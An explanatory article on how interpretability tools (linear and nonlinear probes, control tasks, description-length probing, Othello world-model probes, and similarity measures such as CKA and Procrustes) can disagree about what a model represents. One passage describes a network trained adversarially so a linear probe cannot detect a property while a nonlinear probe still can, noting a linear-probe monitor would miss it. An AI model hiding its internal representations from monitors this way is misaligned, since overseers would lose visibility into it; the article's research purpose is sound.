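# When interpretability tools disagree: how findings about a model's internal representations depend on the measurement method

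## What is being measured, and what it means for two tools to disagree

A neural network turns an input into an output through long lists of numbers that nobody designed. Interpretability research tries to work out what information those numbers contain. For example, researchers might ask whether anything in a language model's numbers marks the sentence "The city of Paris is in France" as true. They can't look up the answer, so they record the numbers while the model processes the sentence, apply a measuring tool and infer the answer from the result. Several tools are available, and two of them can support opposite conclusions about the same model. Whether one of those conclusions is wrong depends on what each tool measures.

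### Activations, layers and the residual stream

Most of the research concerns transformers, the architecture behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector, an ordered list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In every layer an attention module carries information from one token position to another, and a small network, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP, transforms each position separately. Neither overwrites the vector that it receives. Each adds its output to it, and researchers call the running total the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write it (without a rescaling step that matters little here) as

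$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h_\ell$ stands for the vectors after layer $\ell$, and $h'_\ell$ for the vectors once attention has made its addition. The residual stream at layer 20 is therefore the starting vectors plus everything that the modules of the first twenty layers have added.

An activation is the vector that the network computes for one input, or one token, at one layer. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) mainly studies Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per token in the residual stream at each layer. A sentence of eight tokens therefore yields about a million numbers. Researchers rarely keep them all, and many studies record only the activation at the last token. Each token in these models can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the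 last token is the only one that can carry information from the whole statement.

Here, a representation is the set of activations that a layer produces for a set of inputs. For example, 1,594 statements about cities become 1,594 points in a space of 4,096 dimensions.

### Probes, geometric measures and interventions

A decoding probe is a small model that researchers train to predict a property of the input from the activation, while the network itself stays frozen. Most probes are linear. The one that Poulis and colleagues use subtracts the average activation $\mu$, takes a weighted sum of what is left, and squeezes the result into a probability:

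$$p(\text{true} \mid h) = \sigma\big(w \cdot (h-\mu)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The weights $w$ form a vector with as many entries as the activation, so they define a direction in the activation space, called a "truth direction". Poulis and colleagues fitted such a probe to 1,116 city statements at each layer and tested it on the remaining 478. They report AUROC, the chance that the probe gives a random true statement a higher score than a random false one. A value of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is guessing, and a value near 0 means the probe separates true from false almost perfectly but with the labels reversed. From layer 4, the probe classifies plain city statements almost without error, but at layers 4 to 10 it reverses the labels on nearly every negated statement, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia".

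A geometric measure describes how the points are arranged, using statistics such as distances, angles and shares of variance. Many such measures need no labels. Principal component analysis (PCA), for instance, finds the directions along which the points spread out most. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) applied PCA to LLaMA-2 models' representations of short, uncontroversial statements about cities, Spanish vocabulary and the size of numbers. In the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models, true and false statements separated along the top two components. The direction of separation could differ between datasets, however. In the 13-billion model, the direction from false to true for "x is larger than y" statements was opposite to the one for "x is smaller than y" statements, while in the 70-billion model the two datasets shared a direction.

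Probes and geometric measures only observe a model, while an intervention changes an activation during a run to test how the output changes. Marks and Tegmark gave a model two labelled examples followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". A second prompt replaced Chicago with Toronto, making the statement true. They saved the activations from the true version, then ran the false version many times, each time swapping in one saved activation at one token and one layer. For each swap, they recorded how far the balance between the answers "TRUE" and "FALSE" moved. The swaps had an effect in three places: the name of the city, the end of the statement, and the position where the model is about to answer. The end of the statement interested them most because there the model has the whole claim but has not yet turned it into an answer.

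In a later experiment, Marks and Tegmark added a truth direction to the activations at that spot. They scored the result on a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means the model labels false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it labels true ones.

### Where the tools came from

Neuroscientists faced the same problem with brains and developed much of the toolkit. From about 2001, they trained classifiers on patterns of brain activity to identify which image a person was looking at. *Interpreting encoding and decoding models* (Kriegeskorte and Douglas, 2018) distinguishes these decoding models, which predict the stimulus from brain activity, from encoding models, which predict brain activity from the stimulus. It also describes representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from 2008 that compares two systems using the pairwise distances among each system's responses, so individual neurons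 don't have to be matched between them.

Work on the geometry of artificial networks is older still. In 1991, Elman applied PCA to the hidden states of a small recurrent network. Belinkov's *Probing Classifiers* (2021) traces probing to two 2015 studies that predicted grammatical and semantic properties from word vectors. In 2016, Alain and Bengio proposed using linear classifiers to study the intermediate layers of vision models, and for the next three years researchers probed language models for parts of speech, syntax, sentence length and many other properties.

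Researchers began looking for concept directions in large language models around 2022. Burns and colleagues looked for a truth direction without labels, others used labelled statements, and in 2024 Arditi and colleagues reported a direction that switches a chat model's refusals on and off. Among the early objections, Levinstein and Herrmann showed that a set of well-known truth probes failed on sentences containing "not".

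### What "the model represents X" can mean

The plainest reading is that X can be decoded, meaning that some stated family of probes predicts it on inputs the probe has not seen. As Belinkov points out, the score depends on the probe and the probing dataset as well as the model, and some of it may come from what the probe learned by itself, which is why researchers run control tasks with random labels. What counts as "not seen" also matters. Kriegeskorte and Douglas imagine a decoder that tells one photograph of a cat from one photograph of a dog. It would work on signals from the retina, where nothing corresponds to "cat", because any two different images produce different responses. Only a test on other cats and dogs would show that the category itself is decodable.

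A different claim is that the points are arranged by X. If X is truth, true statements lie near other true statements, and truth accounts for a good share of the spread. A probe can decode X without this, by using a direction along which the points hardly vary. The arrangement also depends heavily on what else varies in the data. Marks and Tegmark built their datasets so that little besides truth varied. Even so, when they took the activation over the last word of the statement instead of the punctuation after it, the top components sometimes captured the word itself. For example, sentences ending in "China" formed a cluster whether or not they were true.

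The strongest claim is that the model uses X to produce its output. Philosophers and neuroscientists tend to reserve the word "represent" for this. Kriegeskorte and Douglas say that a pattern of activity represents something if its function is to convey information about it to later regions, which rely on that information for successful behaviour. Harding's criteria for language models, discussed in *Representation in large language models* (2025), also require that the system use the information for its task.

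A probe's ability to decode a property from a model's activations is poor evidence that the model uses that property. Belinkov describes an experiment by Ravichander and colleagues in which probes could predict a property from a model's activations even though the property was the same in every training example, so the model had no reason to learn it. Elazar and colleagues found that properties a probe decoded well could be removed from the activations without much damage to the model's language modelling.

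Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) give a reason for this in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. Suppose that the activations at some layer predict whether a chat model will refuse a request. An earlier layer may hold another concept that influences both the activations and the refusal, in which case changing the activations would not affect the refusal. On their account, even a successful intervention shows only that changing the activations at this layer alters refusals under the tested conditions, and does not identify the mechanism of refusal.

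### Three sources of disagreement

Joshi and colleagues borrow two terms from statistics that help to sort conflicting results. An estimand is the quantity that would answer the question, and an estimator is a procedure that approximates it from data. Every disagreement in the sections that follow arises because the tools have different estimands, because they estimate the same quantity with different bias or error, or because they were applied to different data.

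Both results can be right when the tools measure different things. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports directions that detect falsehood across many domains, from facts to flattery, but steer the model's behaviour less well than directions specific to one domain. These findings are compatible because detecting falsehood and steering behaviour are different tests of a direction. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) similarly reports that many of the features that a truth probe weights have little effect on the model's answer. Different measurements can also be confused when neither involves intervening on the model. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) has to distinguish two counts of the dimensions that correctness occupies, the number over which the activations spread and the number that helps a classifier tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

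Differences in error are more serious, because at least one of the results is wrong. *DirectProbe* (2021) points out that a probing study's result can depend on the optimiser and on the classifier's random starting point, which are unrelated to the network under study. Other errors are systematic. The simplest way to find a truth direction is to subtract the mean activation of false statements from that of true ones. Logistic regression, the usual way to fit a linear probe, gives a different direction. Marks and Tegmark built both directions from statements about cities and found that they classified Spanish–English statements about equally well. But when they used each direction to push false statements towards "TRUE" in the 13-billion-parameter model, the difference-in-means direction scored 0.77 and the logistic regression direction scored 0.13.

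They attribute this to logistic regression tilting its direction to cancel other features that overlap with truth. Kriegeskorte and Douglas warn of the same effect in brain data, where a measurement that carries no information about the stimulus can receive a large weight because it helps to cancel noise. The tilt is an error if the aim is to find the direction along which the model stores truth, but not if the aim is to build a classifier.

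Some tools are too coarse to show a difference that others detect. Poulis and colleagues plotted statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", each with a list of five cities, using the probe's direction as one axis. True and false statements look almost indistinguishable in the plot, although the probe reaches an AUROC of 0.82. Neither the plot nor the score is wrong. If the scores form two bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.82 puts their centres only about 1.3 standard deviations apart, and two clouds of points that close together look like one. The choice of statistic can matter as much as the choice between inspecting a plot and computing a score. *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (2026) finds that the ordinary angle between two directions predicts whether a probe will carry over to new data much less well than an angle that takes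 the spread of the activations into account.

Different inputs are the easiest source of disagreement to overlook. Two papers on "truth in Llama" may use different statements, put different prompts around them, or take activations from different layers and tokens. Bürger and colleagues concluded in 2024, from layer 12 alone, that truth occupies a two-dimensional subspace, with one direction that works for all statements and another that reverses under negation. Poulis and colleagues found that at that layer each direction accounts for roughly 0.33 of the truth-related variance. At layer 7 the reversing direction dominates, by 0.38 to about 0.1, and by the middle layers the general direction dominates. When they placed the question "Is the following correct?" before each statement, the truth direction for simple factual statements was nearly perpendicular to the one found without the question.

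A disagreement between two tools can seem to come from the questions they answer when it actually comes from the inputs they were tested on. Marks and Tegmark built another pair of directions from text that has no truth value and is only more or less probable. Used as probes, these directions do worse than chance on some of the true/false datasets, but the difference-in-means version scored 0.70 when it was used to push false statements towards "TRUE" in the 13-billion-parameter model. The poor accuracy is an average over many datasets, while the intervention used only Spanish–English statements, on which the probes are also accurate. The results therefore don't show that the model uses a direction that a probe cannot decode with. Truth and probability correlate at 0.95 in the Spanish–English statements, which Marks and Tegmark offer as a possible reason for the intervention's effect.

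## How a decoding probe works, and how much of its score belongs to the probe

Researchers have proposed several methods for separating what a probe learned by itself from what the activations contain, and these methods can rank the same layers or probes in opposite orders.

### From activations to a score

To build a probe, researchers save one activation per input at a chosen layer and token position, label every input 0 or 1, and set some inputs aside. On the rest they fit the probe. For logistic regression, this means finding the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ that minimise

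$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[y_i\log p_i+(1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\Big]+\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2,\qquad p_i=\sigma(w\cdot h_i+b)$$

where $h_i$ is the activation for input $i$ and $y_i$ is its label. The sum is the cross-entropy, which grows when the probe gives the correct label a low probability. The last term penalises large weights, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily. Finally, the researchers run the probe on the inputs they set aside and report its accuracy or AUROC.

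The held-out test is essential because activations have so many dimensions. In $d$ dimensions, a linear probe can fit any labelling of up to $d+1$ points, unless the points line up in a special way. Poulis and colleagues had far fewer training statements than dimensions, so without a penalty on the weights, a probe like theirs could probably have fitted random training labels perfectly.

A probe's score, even on held-out data, is hard to interpret without a comparison. Belinkov imagines a probe that scores 87.8 and asks whether that is high or low. Some researchers compare the score with that of always guessing the most common label, or of a probe trained on simpler vectors that ignore context. Others probe a copy of the network with random weights, which often does surprisingly well because even random processing preserves much of the input. Researchers can use human performance, or the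 score of a model trained directly on the task, as an upper limit.

### The control task

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, asked how well a probe can predict labels that the network had no reason to represent. They studied ELMo, a 2018 language model that gives each word a context-free vector (layer 0) and adds context in two further layers. They trained probes to predict which of 45 part-of-speech tags applied to each word in a standard corpus of annotated English.

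For the control task, they drew a random tag for each distinct word and gave every occurrence of the word that tag. "Dog" might always be a verb, whatever the sentence. A probe can solve this task on new sentences only by identifying the word and recalling its arbitrary tag from training. They define selectivity as

$$\text{selectivity}=\text{accuracy on the real task}-\text{accuracy on the control task}$$

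They compared linear probes with multi-layer perceptrons, which pass the activation through one or more hidden layers before predicting the label. A hidden layer of 1,000 units gives a probe on ELMo's 1,024-number vectors over a million weights, while a linear probe has about 46,000. On ELMo's first contextual layer, the results were:

| Probe | Part-of-speech accuracy (%) | Control accuracy (%) | Selectivity |
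|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Linear, restricted to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All four probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but they differ greatly in how much they can memorise. Cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 lowers accuracy by 0.1 points and nearly quadruples selectivity.

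Other ways to restrain a probe had mixed effects. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, was the most popular method, but a rate of 0.4 lowered the larger perceptron's selectivity from 4.5 to 4.1. Training on a tenth or a hundredth of the sentences raised selectivity for parts of speech, presumably because a general rule takes fewer examples to learn than thousands of arbitrary tags. On the harder task of finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, small samples mainly hurt accuracy. Penalising large weights worked better on that task, raising the perceptron's selectivity from −0.7 to 6.2 while reducing accuracy from 92.3% to 90.5%.

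Selectivity does not separate the network's contribution to a score from the probe's. A control accuracy of 92.8% shows that the perceptron could memorise most words, but not that it relied on memorised words to predict the real tags. Hewitt and Liang found some signs that the perceptron was itself combining cues. It often labelled the singular name "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural, a mistake the linear probe made much less often. They suggest that the perceptron had picked up separate cues for a plural and for a name, and combined them.

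The control task also changes how ELMo's layers compare. A linear probe is more accurate on the first contextual layer than on the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity is higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). On a version of ELMo with untrained contextual layers, the probe is almost as accurate as on the second layer, at 96.3%, but its selectivity is only 20.6. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the word itself is easier to read from the first layer, and that knowing the word makes its part of speech much easier to predict. The first layer's small lead in accuracy may therefore come from word identity, though selectivity can't establish that the second layer represents parts of speech better.

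Control tasks suit properties of words because the same words recur in the test sentences. Belinkov notes that it is less clear how to apply them to properties of whole sentences. Truth is one of these properties. If every statement in a dataset is different and gets its own random label, nothing a probe memorises will help it on new statements.

### Should a probe be as strong as possible?

Hewitt and Liang favour probes that memorise poorly. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue that researchers should use the most accurate probe they can train. They take the aim of probing to be an estimate of mutual information, the amount by which knowing the representation $R$ reduces uncertainty about the property $T$:

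$$I(T;R)=H(T)-H(T\mid R)$$

Here $H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the property beforehand and $H(T\mid R)$ is what remains once the activation is known. Nobody can compute the remaining uncertainty directly, but a probe's expected cross-entropy gives an upper limit on it:

$$H_q(T\mid R)=H(T\mid R)+\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$$

The last term measures how far the probe's probabilities $q$ are from the true ones $p$, and it is never negative. For a weak probe this term is large, so the probe underestimates the information. On this definition, a probe measures the information by learning the task, so "the representation encodes the property" and "the probe has learned the task" are not competing explanations.

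Pimentel and colleagues prove that, under this definition, a network's activations contain exactly as much information about parts of speech as the sentence does, provided no two sentences produce the same activations. They can't contain more, because the network computes them from the sentence alone, and they can't contain less, because one could in principle work back from them to the sentence. A perfect probe would therefore measure how much an English sentence reveals about its parts of speech, which is a fact about English rather than about the network. The same would be true of a network with random weights, as long as different sentences get different activations.

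Pimentel and colleagues instead measure how much the context adds. Their control function replaces each activation with a vector that depends only on the word, and they calculate the gain:

$$\mathcal{G}=I(T;R)-I(T;c(R))$$

where $c(R)$ is the replacement vector. They compared multilingual BERT, a transformer that reads whole sentences, with fastText, which supplies one vector per word. In English, the uncertainty about a word's part of speech starts at 3.61 bits. BERT's activations leave 0.23 bits and fastText's vectors 0.39, a gain of 0.16 bits or 4.4%. For grammatical dependencies, where context matters more, the largest gain in any of the eleven languages was about 12%.

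In six of the eleven languages, however, the estimated gain for parts of speech was negative. A true gain can't be negative, since replacing an activation with a word vector only discards information. Pimentel and colleagues attribute the result to limited training data, which left their probes further from perfect on BERT's activations than on fastText's vectors. Because a real probe's score depends on how hard the information is to extract, this result weakens the case for ignoring that difficulty. They acknowledge the problem and recommend that future work properly define ease of extraction.

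Pimentel and colleagues' criticism of control tasks is more persuasive. The best solution to Hewitt and Liang's task is a lookup table that returns each word's tag from the training set and guesses the most common tag for new words. Being bad at memorising therefore raises a probe's selectivity, and they see no reason to penalise memorisation when knowing a language involves so much of it.

### Scoring the effort as well as the accuracy

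Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed a way to measure how easily a probe can extract labels from activations. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If they share a probe that gives the correct label a probability of one half, sending that label takes one bit. If the probability is 0.99, it takes about 0.015 bits. A good probe therefore shortens the message, but Bob doesn't have the trained probe, so the total must also include the bits needed to supply it.

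The online code includes that cost without sending the probe. Alice sends a first small block of labels with no help from any probe. Both of them train the same probe on that block, and she uses it to encode the next one. They then retrain on everything sent so far and continue until Bob has all the labels. The total length is

$$L^{\text{online}}=t_1\log_2 K-\sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\log_2 p_{\theta_i}\big(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\big)$$

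where $K$ is the number of possible labels, $t_1<\dots<t_S=n$ mark the ends of the blocks, and $p_{\theta_i}$ is the probe trained on the first $t_i$ examples. In this formula $x$ stands for the activations and $y$ for the labels. Voita and Titov's first block was 0.1% of the data, and each later training set was about twice as large as the one before. A property that the probe picks up from a few examples gives a short code, while one that it has to memorise gives a long code, even if the final accuracy is the same.

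They repeated Hewitt and Liang's experiment with a probe that had two hidden layers of 1,000 units:

| ELMo layer | Accuracy (%), real / control | Online code (kilobits), real / control |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no context) | 93.7 / 96.3 | 173 / 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 / 91.9 | 96 / 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 / 89.4 | 115 / 717 |

At layer 0, the probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones, because each word has a single vector and a single random tag. The code for the random tags was nevertheless much longer. Across ten probe designs at this layer, accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight, while the code was shorter for the real tags in all ten. Accuracy was also too unstable to rank the two contextual layers. With one random starting point for the probe, layer 1 scored 97.48% and the other 97.31%, but with a different starting point, layer 1 scored 97.38% and the other 97.48%. The two layers'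 code lengths differed clearly with both starting points.

Voita and Titov checked the results with a second method, the variational code, which counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights and prunes units that save fewer bits than they take to describe. On layer 1, the pruned probe had hidden layers of 55 and 35 units for the real tags, compared with 272 and 260 for the random ones. The two codes had very similar total lengths, so the need for few examples and the need for only a small probe seem to reflect the same regularity in the activations.

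Code length doesn't settle which ELMo layer is better for parts of speech, though. Layer 1 has the shorter code, at 96 kilobits against 115, but layer 2 has the higher selectivity. The two measures conflict because selectivity subtracts the score on random tags from the score on real ones. Layer 2 also comes out ahead, by 602 kilobits to 419, when the code length for the real tags is subtracted from that for the random tags. Code length for the real tags alone measures how easy parts of speech are to learn from a layer. The difference measures how much easier they are to learn than arbitrary facts about words, so a layer can score well on it by making words hard to identify.

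### Do the controls agree with one another?

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, argue that control tasks and control functions amount to nearly the same thing. If selectivity is calculated from cross-entropy instead of accuracy, it becomes

$$H_{\text{control}}-H_{\text{real}}=I(T;R)-\big(\mathrm{KL}_{\text{real}}-\mathrm{KL}_{\text{control}}\big)+\text{constant}$$

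where each KL term is the probe's distance from the true probabilities on that task. The error in Pimentel and colleagues' estimate of the gain has the same form, one KL term minus another. Both methods therefore work well when the probe falls short by a similar amount on the real task and on the control. Zhu and Rudzicz also defend Hewitt and Liang's original question. A low cross-entropy can come from a representation rich in information or from a probe that fits the task closely, and the loss alone doesn't reveal which.

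Zhu and Rudzicz's experiments give the equivalence little support. They trained probes with over 10,000 combinations of settings on English, French and Spanish, and ranked them by selectivity and by gain. The correlations between the two rankings were 0.16, 0.09 and 0.14, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. They describe this as strong agreement because it matches the correlation between the accuracy and cross-entropy versions of the same criterion. But those correlations are only 0.06 to 0.18, so switching from accuracy to cross-entropy alone seems to change which probe looks best.

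The derivation also incorrectly assumes that the control labels are independent of the representation. Each word determines its control label, and the activations carry information about the word. This dependence doesn't affect the choice between probes for a single layer, because the information in that layer is the same for all of them. But it can mislead researchers when they compare layers or networks that differ in how easily the word can be read from them.

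*Probing via Prompting* (Li, Cotterell and Sachan, 2022) tested this on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Replacing the model's trained weights with random ones lowered a linear probe's accuracy on the control task from 48.75% to 35.76%, and a perceptron's from 69.58% to 45.71%. If that accuracy depended only on the probe, changing the weights should have made no difference. Part of the control score therefore comes from the network, but selectivity subtracts it as if it came from the probe.

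They noticed the problem because two checks contradicted each other. Besides the usual probes, they tested prompting, which trains a short sequence of vectors to place before the text so that GPT-2 itself produces the label. On random weights, prompting scored 13.14% for parts of speech, barely above the 12.58% for always guessing the most common tag, while the linear probe reached 38.84%. By that check, prompting learns the least on its own. Yet its selectivity on the trained network was 19.80, the lowest of the three methods, compared with 40.81 for the linear probe. The two checks rank the methods in opposite orders because a method that works through the network can also use the trained network's information about words to solve the control task.

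### The Othello case: a nonlinear representation or the wrong labels?

So far the probes have mostly differed in how much they could memorise. A linear probe and a perceptron can also disagree about whether a property is present at all. The best-known example involves the board game Othello, in which two players take turns placing black or white discs on an 8-by-8 board, and each move flips any opposing discs that it traps in a line. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small transformer on 20 million sequences of random legal moves. The network received only the names of the squares played, but 99.99% of its top predictions were legal moves.

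To see whether the network tracked the board, Li and colleagues trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong on at least 20% of squares at every layer, not much better than the 27% to 29% on a network with random weights. A probe with one hidden layer reduced the error to 1.7%. On random weights the same kind of probe stayed above 25%, which is good evidence that the probe wasn't computing the board itself. The researchers concluded that if the network represented the board, it did not do so in a simple linear form.

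In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) kept the same network and changed the labels. The network predicts moves for both players in turn, so they labelled each disc "mine" if it belonged to the current player and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. Black discs are therefore "mine" on odd-numbered moves and "yours" on even-numbered ones. Linear probes reached 99.6% accuracy with these labels but never passed 75.0% with black and white labels, for which nonlinear probes reached 98.7%.

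The arithmetic of the labels explains the gap. Let $s$ be $+1$ when Black is the current player and $-1$ when White is, and let $m$ be $+1$ for "mine" and $-1$ for "yours". If $+1$ also stands for a black disc and $-1$ for a white one, then

$$\text{colour}=s\times m$$

A linear probe can add $s$ and $m$ but can't multiply them. A direction that separates "mine" from "yours" points towards black on half the moves and towards white on the other half, so over a whole game it carries almost no information about colour. A probe with a hidden layer can multiply them, provided the activations also encode whose turn it is. The linear probe's score fits this account, since about 53% of squares are empty and a probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of the rest would score about 76%.

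The original linear probe therefore failed partly because its training data pooled odd- and even-numbered moves. On odd-numbered moves alone, "black" and "mine" are the same label, so a linear probe for black and white trained only on those moves should have succeeded. Li and colleagues were right that linear probes failed on the labels and inputs they used, but it did not follow that the board has no simple linear form.

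Two further findings suggest that "mine" and "yours" match how the network works. Nanda and colleagues found attention heads, the separate units of an attention module, that attend only to the current player's moves or only to the opponent's. They also changed the network's representation of the board by adding a probe direction to the activations, then checked whether the predicted moves were legal on the altered board. Flipping a disc this way left an average of 0.10 errors per position, compared with 2.72 with no intervention. Li and colleagues' method, which adjusts the activations step by step using the nonlinear probe, left 0.12, so the intervention results don't clearly favor either account, though the linear method is much simpler.

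*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) suggests why a network might represent discs as "mine" and "yours". Whether a move is legal depends on which discs are the player's and which are the opponent's, not on their colour. In that paper, linear probes for "mine" and "yours" succeeded even on a single-layer transformer. Evidence that sequence models learn the Othello board also comes from networks other than the original one. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game, including versions of LLaMA-2 and Mistral, and report that they learned highly similar features of the board.

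### A feature that a linear probe cannot find

In Othello, changing the labels was enough to make a linear probe work. A harder case is a small text classifier built as a puzzle for interpretability students. It detects eight properties of a short text, including whether the text mentions a food, a person or a country, each with over 95% accuracy. At a hidden layer of 64 units, a linear probe and a perceptron both reach an AUROC of at least 0.995 for seven of the properties. For "country", the linear probe scores 0.487, which is about chance, while the perceptron scores 0.987.

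Several simple explanations fail. "Country" isn't a logical combination of two other labels, since the best of 63 combinations matches it only 51.2% of the time. The country texts don't form one cluster either, since assigning each text to the nearer class average gives an accuracy of 49.5%. The length of the activation vector helps somewhat, and treating shorter vectors as "country" gives an AUROC of 0.79. A probe that can also use squares and products of the top eight principal components reaches 0.973, and nearly all of its success comes from a single direction.

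That direction turns out to be close to the one for food, with a cosine similarity of 0.87. If $w$ is the food direction and $h$ the activation, the network stores both properties in the same number:

$$\text{food: } w\cdot h>0,\qquad\text{country: } (w\cdot h)^2\text{ is small}$$

The value's sign indicates food, and its distance from zero indicates country. The squared value alone identifies countries with an AUROC of 0.976. Food and country are statistically independent in the data, so the network isn't relying on a correlation between them.

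A linear probe fails here because opposite trends cancel. Mentioning a country lowers $w\cdot h$ towards zero in texts that mention food and raises it towards zero in texts that don't. A linear probe fitted to just one of these groups should therefore easily detect whether a text mentions a country. As in Othello, the pattern is close to linear within each group, but pooling the groups hides it.

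A network can also be trained to hide a property from linear probes. In a variant of the puzzle, a linear classifier was trained to predict "country" from the activations while the network was trained to make that classifier fail. The linear probe's AUROC ended at 0.519 and the perceptron's at 0.974, and the network still classified countries with 94.9% accuracy. A monitor that used only linear probes would have missed the property, even though the network's output usually identified it correctly.

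### What a failed probe shows

Researchers have often read too much into low scores. Belinkov quotes early probing studies that took low accuracy to mean that the network did not represent the property. That conclusion almost never follows in the sense of "represent" that Pimentel and colleagues use, because if different inputs produce different activations, any property that the input determines can in principle be recovered from the activations, however badly a particular probe does.

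A failed probe shows that one family of probes, trained on these labels with this much data, found no rule at this layer and token that carried over to new inputs. For a linear probe with enough data, failure means that no single direction separates the classes across the inputs tested. In the food and country puzzle, for example, the same linear probe succeeded on seven other properties with the same texts, so a shortage of data or a poor fitting procedure is unlikely to explain its failure on the eighth.

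When a perceptron succeeds where a linear probe fails, that doesn't necessarily mean the linear probe was wrong. Suppose a network reads two handwritten numbers from an image and draws their sum. At a layer where the network has identified the numbers but not yet added them, a strong enough probe could do the addition itself, and its high score would wrongly suggest that the layer already represents the sum. In the Othello network, the poor scores on random weights are evidence against that kind of explanation, but they don't rule out a smaller contribution from the probe. The nonlinear probe did have to combine ownership with whose turn it was, and its 98.7% accuracy didn't reveal this.

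## How geometric measures work, and what each one ignores

A probe tests one property at a time. Researchers use geometric measures to compare whole arrangements of activations, such as those from two layers of one network, the same layer after two training runs, or a language model and a vision model. They must decide when two arrangements count as the same. Neurons come in no particular order, so nobody expects the 17th number in one network's activations to match the 17th in another's. Whether a cloud of points still counts as the same after it is rotated, enlarged or stretched is less obvious, and each measure's formula determines the answer. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues point out in *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) that a measure can't distinguish two representations that differ only by a change that doesn't affect its score.

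### Four formulas

Let $X$ be a table of activations with one row for each of $n$ inputs and one column for each dimension, and let $Y$ be the table for the same inputs in another layer or network. We subtract each column's average in both tables so the points are centred on zero.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) correlates the pairwise distances in one space with those in the other:

$$\mathrm{RSA}(X,Y)=\operatorname{corr}_{i<j}\big(D^X_{ij},\,D^Y_{ij}\big)$$

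A thousand inputs give about half a million pairwise distances. Researchers must choose a distance measure and a type of correlation. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) uses cosine distance and a rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the distances.

Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares inner products instead of distances:

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert X^\top Y\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}$$

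Here $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The numerator equals the sum of $(x_i\cdot x_j)(y_i\cdot y_j)$ over all pairs of inputs, so the score approaches 1 when pairs with large inner products in one space also have large inner products in the other.

The orthogonal Procrustes distance is what remains after rotating or reflecting one cloud to fit the other as closely as possible:

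$$d^2(X,Y)=\min_{Q^\top Q=I}\lVert Y-XQ\rVert_F^2=\lVert X\rVert_F^2+\lVert Y\rVert_F^2-2\lVert X^\top Y\rVert_*$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_*$ is the sum of a matrix's singular values. If researchers first scale both tables to the same overall size of 1, the result lies between 0 and 2.

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) looks for a weighted sum of the columns of $X$ and a weighted sum of the columns of $Y$ that correlate as strongly as possible across the inputs. It then looks for a second pair, uncorrelated with the first, and so on:

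$$\rho_i=\max_{u_i,\,v_i}\operatorname{corr}(Xu_i,\,Yv_i)$$

The score is usually an average of the $\rho_i$. A popular variant, projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA), gives more weight to the pairs that account for more of the original activations.

| Measure | Rotating the space or reordering neurons | Scaling everything equally | Any invertible linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA | no effect | no effect | changes the score |
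| Linear CKA | no effect | no effect | changes the score |
| Procrustes | no effect | no effect once both are scaled to size 1 | changes the score |
| Mean canonical correlation | no effect | no effect | no effect |

An invertible linear map can stretch some directions and squash others by any amount, provided it flattens none of them completely. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, show what this does to the scores when two representations vary along the same directions but by different amounts. If $a_i$ and $b_i$ are those amounts, the formulas reduce to

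$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\sum a_i^2b_i^2}{\sqrt{\sum a_i^4}\sqrt{\sum b_i^4}},\qquad d^2=\sum (a_i-b_i)^2,\qquad \rho_i=1\ \text{ for every } i$$

as long as none of the amounts is zero. Take a cloud that varies along three perpendicular directions, with standard deviations of 10, 3 and 3, and compare it with three altered copies:

| Change | Linear CKA (1 = same) | Procrustes (0 = same) | Mean canonical correlation (1 = same) |
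|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate it | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Erase the two weaker directions | 0.99 | 0.16 | 0.33 |
| Give all three directions equal spread | 0.68 | 0.30 | 1 |

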